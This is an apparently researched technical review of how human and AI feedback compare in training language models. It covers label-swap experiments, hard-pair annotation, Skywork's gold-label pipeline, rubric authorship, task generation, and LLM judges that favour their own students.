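| Comparison | Summarization | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against SFT model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

Neither direct comparison between models trained with AI and human labels differed significantly from 50%. For harmless conversation, raters judged each answer separately. They rated 88% of answers harmless from the model trained with AI labels, significantly more than the 76% from the model trained with human labels. The figure for the SFT model was 64%.

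The correction for length matters because both kinds of training made summaries about a quarter longer, and raters may prefer longer answers. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts which summary wins from the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate the result for summaries of equal length. This removed more than half of each model's lead over the SFT model. The models trained on human and AI labels remained tied because their summaries were already almost equally long.

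A tie in such a test does not prove that the labels are equally good. A comparison on 500 inputs has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so it could easily miss a true preference of 53% to 47%. Results would also vary between training runs with different random seeds.

The swap was also imperfect because it changed more than who made the judgement. The AI labels were probabilities, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for the other, while the human labels were plain choices. A probability carries more information because it distinguishes a close call from a clear one. On summarization, the two reward models also started from different versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, although this changed their accuracy by only about one point.

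The AI labels also depended on human input. Lee and colleagues tried up to 11 labelling prompts per task and used the one whose labels agreed best with a sample of 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs. On summarization, this raised agreement from 76.1% for the simplest prompt to 78.0%. To test whether this small improvement mattered, they trained a separate model on the labels from each of these two prompts. Raters preferred the model trained on the better labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. Without human labels to guide the choice of prompt, the model trained on AI labels might therefore have done worse than the one trained on human labels on this task.

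Automated judgement also helped select the model trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to test by having an LLM compare each version's answers with the SFT model's, and by reading roughly a dozen examples themselves.

Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which made models worse in the comparison by Banerjee and colleagues. After correcting for length, they found no meaningful improvement with either human or AI labels, so better labels may not be enough to make the dataset useful.

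A label swap may also understate what an AI judge can do, because it limits the judge to a way of working that suits people. An AI judge can score every answer a model writes during reinforcement learning, which would be impossible for people. Lee and colleagues tested this by having PaLM 2 Extra-Small rate summaries from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model. Raters preferred the resulting model's summaries 60% of the time over those of a model trained with a reward model built from the same judge's labels. A developer choosing between human and AI feedback would want to compare the best use of each, which a label swap does not do.

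### When the judge is better than the teacher

PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the model it helped train. A gain over the SFT model could therefore come from giving a small model access to a better one. A developer might get the same benefit more simply by training on the better model's answers.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Many open models at the time learned first from answers by GPT-3.5 and then from preference labels by the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this recipe with prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, using 10% of the prompts for SFT and the rest for DPO on GPT-4's labels. Training on the labels raised the AlpacaEval win rate compared with SFT alone, by more than 10 percentage points in some cases but by much less for Llama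 7B.

They then had GPT-4 write the SFT answers instead of GPT-3.5. SFT alone matched or beat the recipe that combined GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's labels. As a final control, they used GPT-4 both to write the SFT answers and to label the pairs, and the labels added little or nothing to SFT alone. The same happened when Claude did both.

How much the AI labels helped therefore depended on the SFT answers, as it did for the reward model in HelpSteer2. Testing the labels only after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers credits them with an improvement that better answers could also have produced.

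Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 actions. The teacher's choices rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training the student on labelled pairs of its own choices improves it, but it stays well below the teacher because the pairs contain hardly any actions as good as the teacher's. Training it to copy the teacher works better. If the student already made some choices above the 80th percentile, training on labels could make it better than the teacher.

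The model that supplied the labels also judged AlpacaEval, with the same prompt. This should have favoured the labels, so the lack of a gain is more convincing. But the experiment included no human labels or human raters, so it cannot show whether people would have been better judges than GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the result to human feedback. People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so human labels may improve on human-written answers even when the same people supply both.

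A weak starting point affects only part of the evidence from Lee and colleagues. Their two models started from the same SFT model, so its weakness gave neither kind of label an advantage in the direct comparison, but it could inflate both models' lead over the SFT model. That lead did not depend entirely on a stronger judge. On summarization, labels from a judge the same size as the trained model still gave a win rate of 68% over the SFT model. In helpful conversation, a model that learned from its own ratings beat its starting version 66% of the time. AI feedback can thus help without a better model providing it, although a developer should still check whether better SFT answers would be enough.

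### Agreement with people and the quality of the trained model

Researchers often report how frequently an AI judge agrees with human labels. This agreement is much easier to measure than the quality of a model trained on the judge's labels, but the two measures can lead to different conclusions. Lee and colleagues measured both. The middle columns below show how often each reward model agreed with human preferences that it had not seen in training.

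| Task | Reward model from human labels | Reward model from AI labels | Raters' verdict on the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 79.3% | 74.2% | No significant difference |
| Helpful conversation | 76.0% | 67.8% | No significant difference |
| Harmless conversation | 72.1% | 69.7% | AI labels better |

The human labels produced the more accurate reward model every time, but never a significantly better language model. One reason is that the accuracy test favoured the human labels, because the test labels came from the same annotation project. A reward model can score higher on that test by learning the habits of the project's annotators, which other raters may not share.

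The AI labels that produced the more accurate reward model could even produce the language model that raters liked less. For summarization, the simplest prompt led to a reward model with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for the more detailed prompt, but raters preferred the language model trained with the detailed prompt.

Agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with one another. In the summarization data, they did so 73% to 77% of the time. The AI judge's 78% is similar but not quite comparable, because Lee and colleagues measured it only on pairs where the annotator had been confident. Many datasets have no such benchmark. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a review of major RLHF papers found that most did not report agreement between annotators in their methods.

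The kind of disagreement matters as well as the amount. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) writes g for the probability that a person prefers the first of two answers and g̃ for the probability that the AI judge does. The AI labels are biased wherever

$$\tilde{g}(y_1, y_2 \mid x) \neq g(y_1, y_2 \mid x)$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, while the AI judge picks it only 10% of the time. A single human label matches the majority view 60% of the time, a majority vote among five people 68%, and a vote among 25 people about 85%. Adding AI labels reduces agreement with the human majority, because a vote among 25 of them picks the longer answer almost every time. Taking 32 votes per pair, as in the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, could therefore reduce noise but not bias.

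A reward model learns from thousands of related pairs, so random errors tend to cancel out, while consistent ones become part of what it rewards. Two judges that each agree with people on 78% of pairs could train very different models if one makes scattered mistakes and the other always favours long answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. If so, a larger dataset should help more when the labels are human, and comparisons on small datasets may undervalue human labels.

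### Newer judges

PaLM 2 and GPT-4 are now old, and using newer models as judges could change the results in either direction. Stronger judges may make fewer mistakes than human annotators on ordinary pairs, but developers also give them harder pairs to judge.

The appendix of *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes a more recent swap. The researchers took a dataset in which people had chosen between two answers, computed an alignment score for each answer, and built one training set from the human choices and another from the scores. On the pairs where the two disagreed, the score-based labels led to the better model. These pairs make the test sensitive to the source of the judgement because their labels are opposite in the two training sets.

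The study evaluates a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on MT-Bench, where an LLM judges the answers. That judge may share the preferences behind the automated scores. Blind human raters could tell whether the score-based labels corrected human mistakes or only matched the judge's preferences.

*AIR* (2025) is a good template for a larger experiment. It examines annotations, prompts and answer pairs one at a time, and trains an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO on 30,000 pairs in every run. For annotations, it compares different kinds of AI judge. Adding a human-labelled copy of the same pairs would turn this into a label swap. At the prices Lambert gives, one human label per pair would cost roughly $30,000 to $300,000, which a large developer could afford but most university groups would find expensive.

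*VA-Judger* (2026), which describes a reward model for video clips with sound, gives a recent example of where current judges still struggle. On 200 pairs of clips with similar overall quality, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people only 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The judge probably did better than guessing, but not by much. The researchers therefore had people choose the better clip in all 9,146 hard pairs.

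That was a reasonable precaution, but the 60% does not measure how much the human labels improved the result. Gemini was close to the limit if two people would agree on only 65% of such pairs, but it was missing something that most people notice if they would agree on 90%. Measuring the improvement would require training a second reward model on Gemini's choices for the same pairs.

These experiments offer little guidance for expert work. The raters in the study by Lee and colleagues compared summaries and chatbot replies, not medical or legal advice. Lee and colleagues recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, because an AI judge can pass its biases on to the model it trains, which could do serious harm in these fields. They did not test expert labels, so this recommendation rests on their judgement of the risk.

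### Sending the hard pairs to people

Developers can divide a dataset between human and model labellers. According to Lambert, later studies that tested models on a broader range of tasks found that it worked best to have people label a set of challenging pairs and models label the rest.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe one way to find the challenging pairs:

1. An LLM labels every pair.
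2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores both answers in each training pair.
3. The researchers sort the pairs by how far the score of the preferred answer exceeds that of the rejected one.
4. Pairs with a large positive difference keep their AI labels, because the reward model finds them consistent with the rest of the data.
5. Pairs with a strongly negative difference have probably received the wrong label, so the researchers reverse it without asking anyone.
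6. People label the next most doubtful pairs. A new reward model then trains on their labels and the reliable AI labels, and the process repeats.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's conversation data. They report that its labels were about as accurate as full human annotation and took 6% to 7% of the human work.

Human labels correct more mistakes when they are spent on pairs the LLM is likely to have mislabelled. Suppose an LLM labels 10,000 pairs and gets 22% of them wrong, and the developer has the budget for 650 human labels. On randomly chosen pairs, the human labels would correct about 143 mistakes. If the developer can find pairs on which the LLM is wrong half the time, the same number of human labels would correct about 325. Most of the 2,200 mistakes would still remain, so the method also has to reverse some labels automatically and leave doubtful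 pairs out of training.

Models trained on the mixed labels did better than models trained on human labels for the full dataset. Closer agreement with the human labels cannot explain this, since the fully human dataset matches them perfectly. Xu and colleagues credit their curation of the data. Their method selects pairs as well as labelling them, and dropping confusing pairs might also have helped the model trained on human labels, so a fair comparison would train both models on the same pairs.

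The method could also miss a bias that affects easy and hard pairs alike. If the LLM always prefers longer answers, the reward model will learn this quickly and score such pairs with confidence, so the pairs would keep their AI labels and people would rarely see them. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a small sample of the confident pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100, enough to reveal a gross misunderstanding of the task but perhaps not a mild preference for length.

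Adding AI labels to a full set of human labels is a different matter. Lee and colleagues tried this on summarization. The combined labels gave a win rate of 71% over the SFT model, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. The SFT model's win rate against itself would be 50%, and AI labels alone had reached 71% in the main experiment. The interaction is therefore roughly

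$$71 - 74 - 71 + 50 = -24$$

This figure is approximate because it combines results from separate rating sessions. But it is large and negative, which suggests that models learned much the same thing from either set of labels, as with the two inputs in case A.

The two experiments are compatible. A human label adds nothing when the AI label for that pair is already right, and adds the most when the AI label is wrong. The value of human labels therefore depends on which pairs people label, and an average over the whole dataset does not show this.

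### Why laboratories still buy human preferences

Researchers now largely accept that AI labels can match human ones on the tasks tested so far. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, draws this conclusion for summarization and dialogue, citing Lee and colleagues. Much of the support therefore still comes from a 2023 experiment with small models. Lambert adds that early work in this area used narrow tests, mostly of chat.

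According to Lambert, many in the industry regard human preference data as a substantial advantage over competitors. He advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, but expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually. He predicts that AI feedback will never fully replace human data.

Both positions can be right because they concern different comparisons. Academic experiments test whether AI labels can produce a model that raters like as much as one trained on human labels. A company with a strong model may want something more specific, such as a particular tone or answers that suit its own customers. A public model has little information about these aims unless someone writes them into its instructions. Competitors can also buy labels from the same public model, so those labels give the company no lasting advantage.

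Companies may also overestimate the value of their human data, because those that have spent years building annotation teams have reasons to keep them. Lambert mentions the hypothesis that human labels allow finer control over products and a model's personality, but says nobody has studied it. A label swap could test this hypothesis if the pairs differed mainly in tone or personality and the raters knew what the company wanted.

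## Human work inside automated steps

Replacing human labels with AI labels removes people from one step, but the AI judge may still depend on human work done elsewhere. Lee and colleagues, for example, used thousands of human-labelled pairs to choose their judge's prompt. Their experiment estimates the effect of replacing human labels on the training pairs, which is a smaller change than using no human labels at all.

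### Direct and inherited input

Human input to a training example is direct when a person made part of the example, such as its prompt, its answer or the judgement of that answer. It is inherited when the person's work reached the example through a model or a general rule. The same work can be direct input to one example and inherited input to others. Suppose a doctor marks the better of two answers about asthma. If a reward model trains on this pair, the doctor's label is direct input. If the developer also shows the labelled pair to an AI judge as an example, and the judge then labels 1,000 other pairs, the doctor's judgement is inherited input to those pairs.

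Human work commonly enters automated steps in seven forms, and researchers can test each by removing it:

| Human work | How an automated step uses it | What removing it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | A model writes variations on them | The model invents prompts without them |
| Example labels | An AI judge sees them in its prompt | The same judge works without examples |
| Written principles | A judge applies them to every answer | The judge only hears "choose the better answer" |
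| Rubrics | A grader checks answers against them | A model writes rubrics for the same prompts |
| Reference answers | A grader compares answers with them, or a model turns them into rubrics | The grader or rubric writer works without them |
| Unit tests | A program runs them to compute the reward | A model writes tests for the same code |
| Preferences behind the generator | A preference-trained model writes prompts or answers | A version from before preference training writes them |

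Removing one form of human work leaves the others in place. In *SynthRL* (2025), a model writes harder variants of existing questions, and an automated check confirms that they are correct and more difficult. No person writes the new questions, but each is based on a seed question. Ashok and May similarly gave their generator human examples every time it wrote a synthetic one.

Claims about automation often cover only one of these forms. *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for agents that operate mobile phones "without requiring any human annotation". A model generated the tasks, and Alibaba's instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct judged whether the agent had completed them. The claim is fair if it means that nobody labelled the agent's attempts, but the training still relied indirectly on whatever human work Alibaba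 had used to tune the judge.

### A small set of human labels in a large dataset

The best-documented example of inherited input is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a set of reward models from the company Skywork AI. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. More than 99% of the pairs contained machine-written prompts or answers. The team kept 26 million pairs and used them to train models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

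People labelled a "gold" set, and LLMs labelled a larger "silver" set. The first stage had eight rounds, and each round worked as follows:

1. A reward model trained on the silver pairs. For each gold pair, it then estimated the probability p that the answer people had preferred was the better one.
2. A search program looked for new pairs similar to the gold pairs that the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about. It retrieved eight new pairs for each wrong prediction, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, for each correct one. A gold pair with p = 0.6 therefore led to four new pairs, and one with p = 0.95 to a single pair.
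3. Several LLMs labelled the new pairs by voting. Their prompt included up to eight similar gold pairs with the human labels.

People added to the gold set during the first stage but labelled nothing in the second, which covered tens of millions of pairs. The team trained another reward model on gold pairs alone and used it, together with the best reward model from the first stage, to decide which existing labels to trust. Where the best model disagreed with a label, LLMs decided, again with gold examples in their prompts. The second stage had no direct human input from the team, but the gold labels still influenced it through the two reward models and the LLMs' prompts.

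Liu and colleagues put the gold set, the pairs that people fully verified, at fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs, or under 2%. Their other figures suggest it was far smaller. A team that produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for nine months would have labelled about 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, or 0.3% to 0.5% of the total.

A check of the second stage indicates that the gold labels had a wide influence. People who examined samples of the pairs filtered by the two reward models agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of those that it reversed. When the team used two of its older reward models as the filter, people agreed with 71% and 60%. The older models were trained on different data, so the gold labels may not explain the whole improvement.

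### One round with parts removed

Liu and colleagues ran an ablation on the first round to find out which parts mattered. They scored each version of the reward model by its average accuracy on a set of benchmarks.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| LLMs filter the new pairs without gold examples | 0.1 |
| People filter the new pairs | 2.3 over the starting model |
| The LLM labellers see gold examples | 0.9 over plain LLM labelling |

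The team notes that 0.1 point may be chance variation. The 0.9-point gain nearly isolates the effect of inherited input, because the labeller is still a group of LLMs and only the human examples in its prompt are new. But the team gives the gain relative to "raw LLM annotation in the human curation variant", which could mean that both sides of the comparison already included human filtering. If so, the examples add 0.9 points to human labels, and might add more or less without those labels.

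The 2.3 points for human filtering are also hard to interpret, because the annotators had a lot of automated help. In a separate experiment, the team took this help away:

| How people labelled the pairs | Score | Gain over the start |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | |
| They saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| They also had guidance written by LLMs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
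| They also had search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The guidance gave the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a user would want from a good answer, and instructions for judging that particular pair. Under the full protocol, annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and an LLM to run code. For many objective pairs, an LLM had marked each answer correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. The team classifies the whole process as human annotation because it did not let annotators rely entirely on LLMs and a person always made the final decision.

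Of the 3.2 points, 2.8 appeared only when people had automated help. We should not credit those 2.8 points to automation, since LLMs working alone gained just 0.1. Treating unaided people and unaided LLMs as the two inputs gives an interaction of about 2.7 points (74.2 − 71.4 − 71.1 + 71.0). This resembles case B, in which each input needs the other. The figure is rough because it combines two experiments, and because the LLMs that worked alone may not have had the same tools. The experiment lacks an arm in which an LLM receives the same guidance, searches and test results as the annotators and makes the final decision. Without that arm, we cannot tell how much of the 74.2 came from the person's judgement and how much from the information they received.

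The first gain in the table, 0.4 points, may be an effect of which pairs were chosen rather than of labelling. People labelled a different subset of pairs under each method, and reward models that the team had trained on these subsets beforehand differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain therefore doesn't show whether unaided annotators helped. The next gain, from 71.4 to 72.1, is only slightly larger than 0.6 points. The last, from 72.1 to 74.2, is more than three times 0.6 points and much harder to attribute to the choice of subset.

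Human curation gained 2.3 points over the starting model in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, a difference that Liu and colleagues do not explain. The second figure may include the effect of showing gold examples to the LLM labellers, since 2.3 + 0.9 = 3.2. The team writes that it left all other components of its final method unchanged in the second experiment, and that method includes the examples. If this is the reason, better human labels helped in two ways, by improving the gold set and by giving the LLMs better examples to follow.

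The "human" labels in the gold set were also hard for people to reproduce without LLM tools. Annotators who relabelled gold pairs without these tools agreed with the original labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. LLMs with human guidance and gold examples agreed on 93% and 84%. This test favours the LLMs, because annotators had used LLMs to produce the original labels. But the results also mean that a company that bought 100,000 labels from people without such tools would get quite different labels from those in Skywork's gold set.

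### Eight rounds without human guidance

Liu and colleagues limited their main ablation to one round because they considered ablating the full pipeline infeasible. The pipeline is recursive, so removing human labels from the first round would have changed the reward model's mistakes and therefore which pairs the search program found in the second round. Each version of the pipeline that included people would then have needed its own annotation, and the original annotation took about nine months.

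In a cheaper experiment described in an appendix, the team repeated the eight rounds on the same data but had a reward model and LLMs filter the pairs, with no new human labels and no gold examples. In a variant of each run, the team also put rejected pairs back into the dataset with their labels reversed.

| Round | Human guidance | No human guidance | Human guidance, with reversed pairs | No human guidance, with reversed pairs |
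|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 71.0 |
| 5 | 76.8 | 73.4 | 82.0 | 72.8 |
| 8 | 79.0 | 74.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |

Scores were 2.5 points higher with human guidance after one round and 4.8 points higher after eight. The gap was 2.4 points in round 7, so it did not grow steadily, but the final figures suggest that a one-round ablation can understate the value of human labels in a repeated process. By the last round, reversing rejected labels added 4.0 points when people had guided the selection and 0.3 points when they had not.

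The run without human guidance still seems to have received some indirectly. In each round, it used that round's best reward model as a filter, which appears to come from the human-guided run. If so, the 4.8-point gap is the effect of removing human labels and gold examples while keeping a filter that had learned from both. Removing the filter's human input as well would require training a separate filter in each round of the automatic run, and the gap might then be wider.

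Better AI labellers could narrow this gap. The team could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models of the time at scale. It tested a judge that combined the votes of all the LLMs it had used for labelling. This judge averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, compared with 88.6 for the team's best reward model. It scored higher on two benchmarks that mostly test correctness and lower on the other five. Gold labels may therefore matter less for factual and technical questions with newer models than they did in these experiments.

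All of these scores describe reward models, so the team also tested whether its reward models produce better language models. The table gives average scores on four chat benchmarks after reinforcement learning with different reward models:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with Skywork's older 8B reward model | 31.6 | 45.9 |
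| Reinforcement learning with the new 8B reward model | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Language models trained with the new reward model were clearly better than those trained with the old one, and both results were slightly above those of the official instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The two reward models differ both in the amount of data and in how the team selected it, so the 6 to 9 point difference does not measure the contribution of human labels. To measure that, the team would have had to train language models with the two reward models from the eighth round, which scored 79.0 and 74.2.

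### Who writes the rubric

Rubrics allow cleaner tests because researchers can change who writes the rubric while keeping the prompts, the grader and the model in training the same. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this with medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning on about 3,500 prompts. GPT-4o mini graded the answers against either the doctors' rubrics or rubrics written by a model. They then tested the trained models on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

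| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader gives an overall score | 23.9% |
| Grader gives an overall score after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics based on reference answers did 1.1 points better than the human ones. This difference is too small to establish a winner, because Gunjal and colleagues give no margin of error and report 37.2% for a very similar set-up elsewhere in the paper. The test should have favoured the human rubrics, since doctors had written the test criteria for the same benchmark, so the tie is a fairly strong result for the model-written ones.

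But those rubrics relied indirectly on human input. The model that wrote them had seen reference answers, which the researchers use as a substitute for expert supervision. Without the reference answers, the score fell by 3.9 points. The tie is between rubrics written by experts and rubrics that a model derived from good answers. A developer might save money by asking experts for answers instead of rubrics, but the experiment does not support dropping the experts altogether.

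A better rubric writer can make up some of the loss. When the researchers tried six models without reference answers, scores ranged from 31.1% to 34.2%, with GPT-4o at the top. Human rubrics were therefore worth 2.8 points compared with the model-written rubrics in the table, but only 0.6 compared with GPT-4o's. (The six runs used slightly more training prompts, so the second figure is approximate.)

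The way a model writes rubrics also affects how much they help. *Writer-R1* (2026) compares two ways of generating them for creative and other open-ended writing, with matched training budgets. Rubrics built in separate steps raised the trained model's score by 0.091 over SFT without rubrics, while rubrics written in a single call lowered it by 0.006. A researcher who compared human rubrics only with single-call rubrics would overestimate the human contribution.

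Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, combined the two sources. People wrote about 49,000 criteria for some 3,400 training prompts. During training, another model compared pairs of answers and added criteria that the human rubric had missed. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

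Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and c_k is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the human rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about acids gets the same full score as one that doesn't. If the model adds a criterion worth 3 points for staying on the subject, the focused answer scores 12/12 and the other scores 9/12, so training can favour the focused one.

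Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 8% over training with the human rubrics alone. They tested on public benchmarks and on human rubrics without any added criteria, so the gain did not come simply from grading the model on the new criteria. This comparison measures what automated criteria add to human ones. Measuring the value of the human criteria would require another run in which the model writes the whole rubric.

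Some researchers compare rubrics without training a model on them. *Rubricon* (2026) uses the same verifier to grade answers with generated and expert rubrics, and measures whether both rank the answers alike. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares the rubrics' content, and finds that rubrics a model writes without examples share little wording with human-written rubrics and only moderately match their meaning. These tests take little compute, but their results may not predict the quality of the trained model. In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a rubric was useful if it rewarded good answers, whether or not a doctor would have written the same criteria.

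Calling a rubric model-written can also hide a lot of human work. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that learned from human preferences to write rubrics for research reports. Replacing the experts' rubrics with this model's would remove the experts' work but still rely on the people who supplied the preferences.

The results from medicine may not hold for tasks where AI judges are worse at recognizing quality. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that standard judges, and even generated rubrics, underrate expert human writing relative to fluent model prose. A model trained on such rewards would learn to write worse. It is also uncertain whether the results hold for larger models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes training with expert-written rubrics on models of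 4 to 235 billion parameters. Expert rubrics can evidently be useful at that scale, but the direct comparison with model-written rubrics comes from a model of 7 billion parameters.

### Who makes the tasks

For reinforcement learning tasks, the closest comparison is the self-play experiment by Wei and colleagues, which compared bugs that a model created itself with problems described by people. The self-play version depended on the researchers' instructions as well as on human-written software and its tests. When the researchers only asked the model to create bugs, it settled on superficial one-line changes that taught it little. They got better bugs by telling it to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes. They also devised automatic checks, one of which repairs each altered file in turn to confirm that it contributes to the bug. A few paragraphs of human instructions therefore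 shaped every task in the run, although an inventory of the training data would list no human-written tasks.

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from 101 seed issues and added a stronger teacher model. If the student model failed a task every time but the teacher reliably solved it, the student trained on the teacher's solution. Tasks that the student then solved only some of the time went into reinforcement learning. After two rounds, the score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had risen by 4 points to 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro, and by 6.2 points to 17.2% on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests command-line work.

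The researchers compared this method with two others at roughly equal budgets:

| Comparison method | SWE-growth's lead on SWE-bench Pro | Lead on TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without a teacher | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Self-play with a teacher, used in a simpler way | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Subtracting the rows shows that using a teacher in the simpler way added 0.8 and 1.6 points. The rest of the lead came from choosing tasks that the teacher could do and the student could not. The teacher may have inherited a large amount of human work, but the comparison measures only the teacher's overall effect. Measuring the contribution of that human work would require a different teacher, built with less human input.

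Neither experiment tests the tasks that companies now buy from experts for hundreds or thousands of dollars each. To test them, researchers would need to commission new tasks from experts, generate others automatically for the same software or subject, and use the same checks and training settings for both. The experts should also see where the current model fails, since the self-play methods adapt their tasks to the model.

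### A generator without preference training

The human preference data used to train the model that generates prompts, answers or labels is the hardest form of inherited input to test. Gunjal and colleagues used six models to write rubrics. The models differed in size and maker, but all had gone through post-training, so comparing them does not show what that training contributed.

A more informative test would use two versions of one model, saved before and after preference training. Both would answer the same prompts, and researchers would train a new model on each set of answers. Wei and colleagues used a generator close to the earlier version, a checkpoint that had gone through SFT but not yet reinforcement learning. However, they were comparing sources of tasks, so they had no reason to add a generator from later in training.

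The difference between the two versions would reflect both the training algorithm and the human labels. To separate these effects, researchers could carry out a label swap one generation earlier by training a third version on AI labels for the same preference pairs. If the models that learn from the second and third versions perform equally well, AI labels could have replaced the human preferences behind the generator for that purpose.

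Even this test would not produce a generator free of human preferences, because the SFT data and the web pages used in pretraining may both include answers from other preference-trained models. DeepSeek found answers from OpenAI's models in web pages used in pretraining.

### Where to draw the line

Adding up all the human input that ever reached a model, whether direct or inherited, does not give a usable measure of human contribution, because there is no model without human input to compare against. An AI labeller that is given no gold examples still draws on the human preferences used to train it. If those preferences are removed too, it still draws on the human writing in its pretraining data, and without that writing there would be no language model to test. By this count, every model depends entirely on people, which does not help a developer decide whether to hire more annotators.

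Counting only direct input, by contrast, understates the human contribution. The second stage of Skywork's pipeline would be classed as free of human input, even though gold labels had shaped both of its filters and appeared in its labellers' prompts.

Researchers who make a claim about human input should therefore state which step they removed, what they put in its place, and what they kept. For Skywork, they might write: "We removed human labels and gold examples for eight rounds, had LLMs label the pairs instead, and kept the reward models from the human-guided run as filters. The average score fell from 79.0 to 74.2." This is longer than "less than 2% human", but another team could try to reproduce the result, and a developer could use it to decide whether to pay for a gold set.

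Some people want to know about all the human work behind an automated step, for instance to judge whether AI development could continue if people stopped contributing. They can make the question answerable by choosing a cutoff date. Both sides of the comparison, with and without people, may use every text, dataset and model that exists on that date, and only later human work counts. If the date is the day before Skywork's annotators started, both sides may use the public preference pairs and the existing LLMs. The side without people cannot use the filters trained on gold labels, though the team's automatic run seems to have kept them.

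A developer deciding what to buy next would choose today's date as the cutoff. An earlier cutoff makes the comparison harder to run. For example, to find out what post-training would be like if nobody had ever ranked a chatbot's answers, researchers would have to exclude every model that learned from such rankings and find pretraining text that contains none of those models' output.

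## Measuring a contribution without being misled

Researchers can state exactly which step they removed and what they put in its place, and still mismeasure that step's contribution. The judge may favour one condition of the experiment, or the difference may be due to chance. Training may also have improved the model without using the information in the labels, or taught it to score well on the test without improving the skill being tested.

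### Judges that favour their own students

Many experiments use an LLM judge to compare the finished models. If the same LLM also wrote the training data for one of them, it may prefer that model's answers because they resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) measured this effect. The study had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. All three LLMs then judged these student models against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

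The table shows how two judges compared the same two Mistral students on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Judge | Student trained on GPT-4o's answers wins | Student trained on Gemini's answers wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge preferred its own student. The GPT-4o student won 46% of comparisons on average across both judges, and each judge moved the result about 9 points towards its own student. Li and colleagues express this shift as a leakage score, the extra wins a judge gives its student as a percentage of that student's average win rate. The score is 19.9% for one student and 16.9% for the other, or 18.4% on average.

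Suppose human and synthetic answers are equally good for training, but GPT-4o both writes the synthetic answers and judges the result. A 9-point bias towards the synthetic data would turn a tie into a 59% win rate for it. The human answers get no corresponding advantage, because no LLM wrote them.

The size of the bias depends on how closely the judge is related to the generator. These are average scores for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini on the two benchmarks:

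| Relationship between judge and generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score was only 5.2% when the LLMs labelled preference pairs for DPO instead of writing answers for SFT. Experiments that replace human labels with LLM labels are therefore less exposed to this bias than experiments that replace human answers with synthetic ones.

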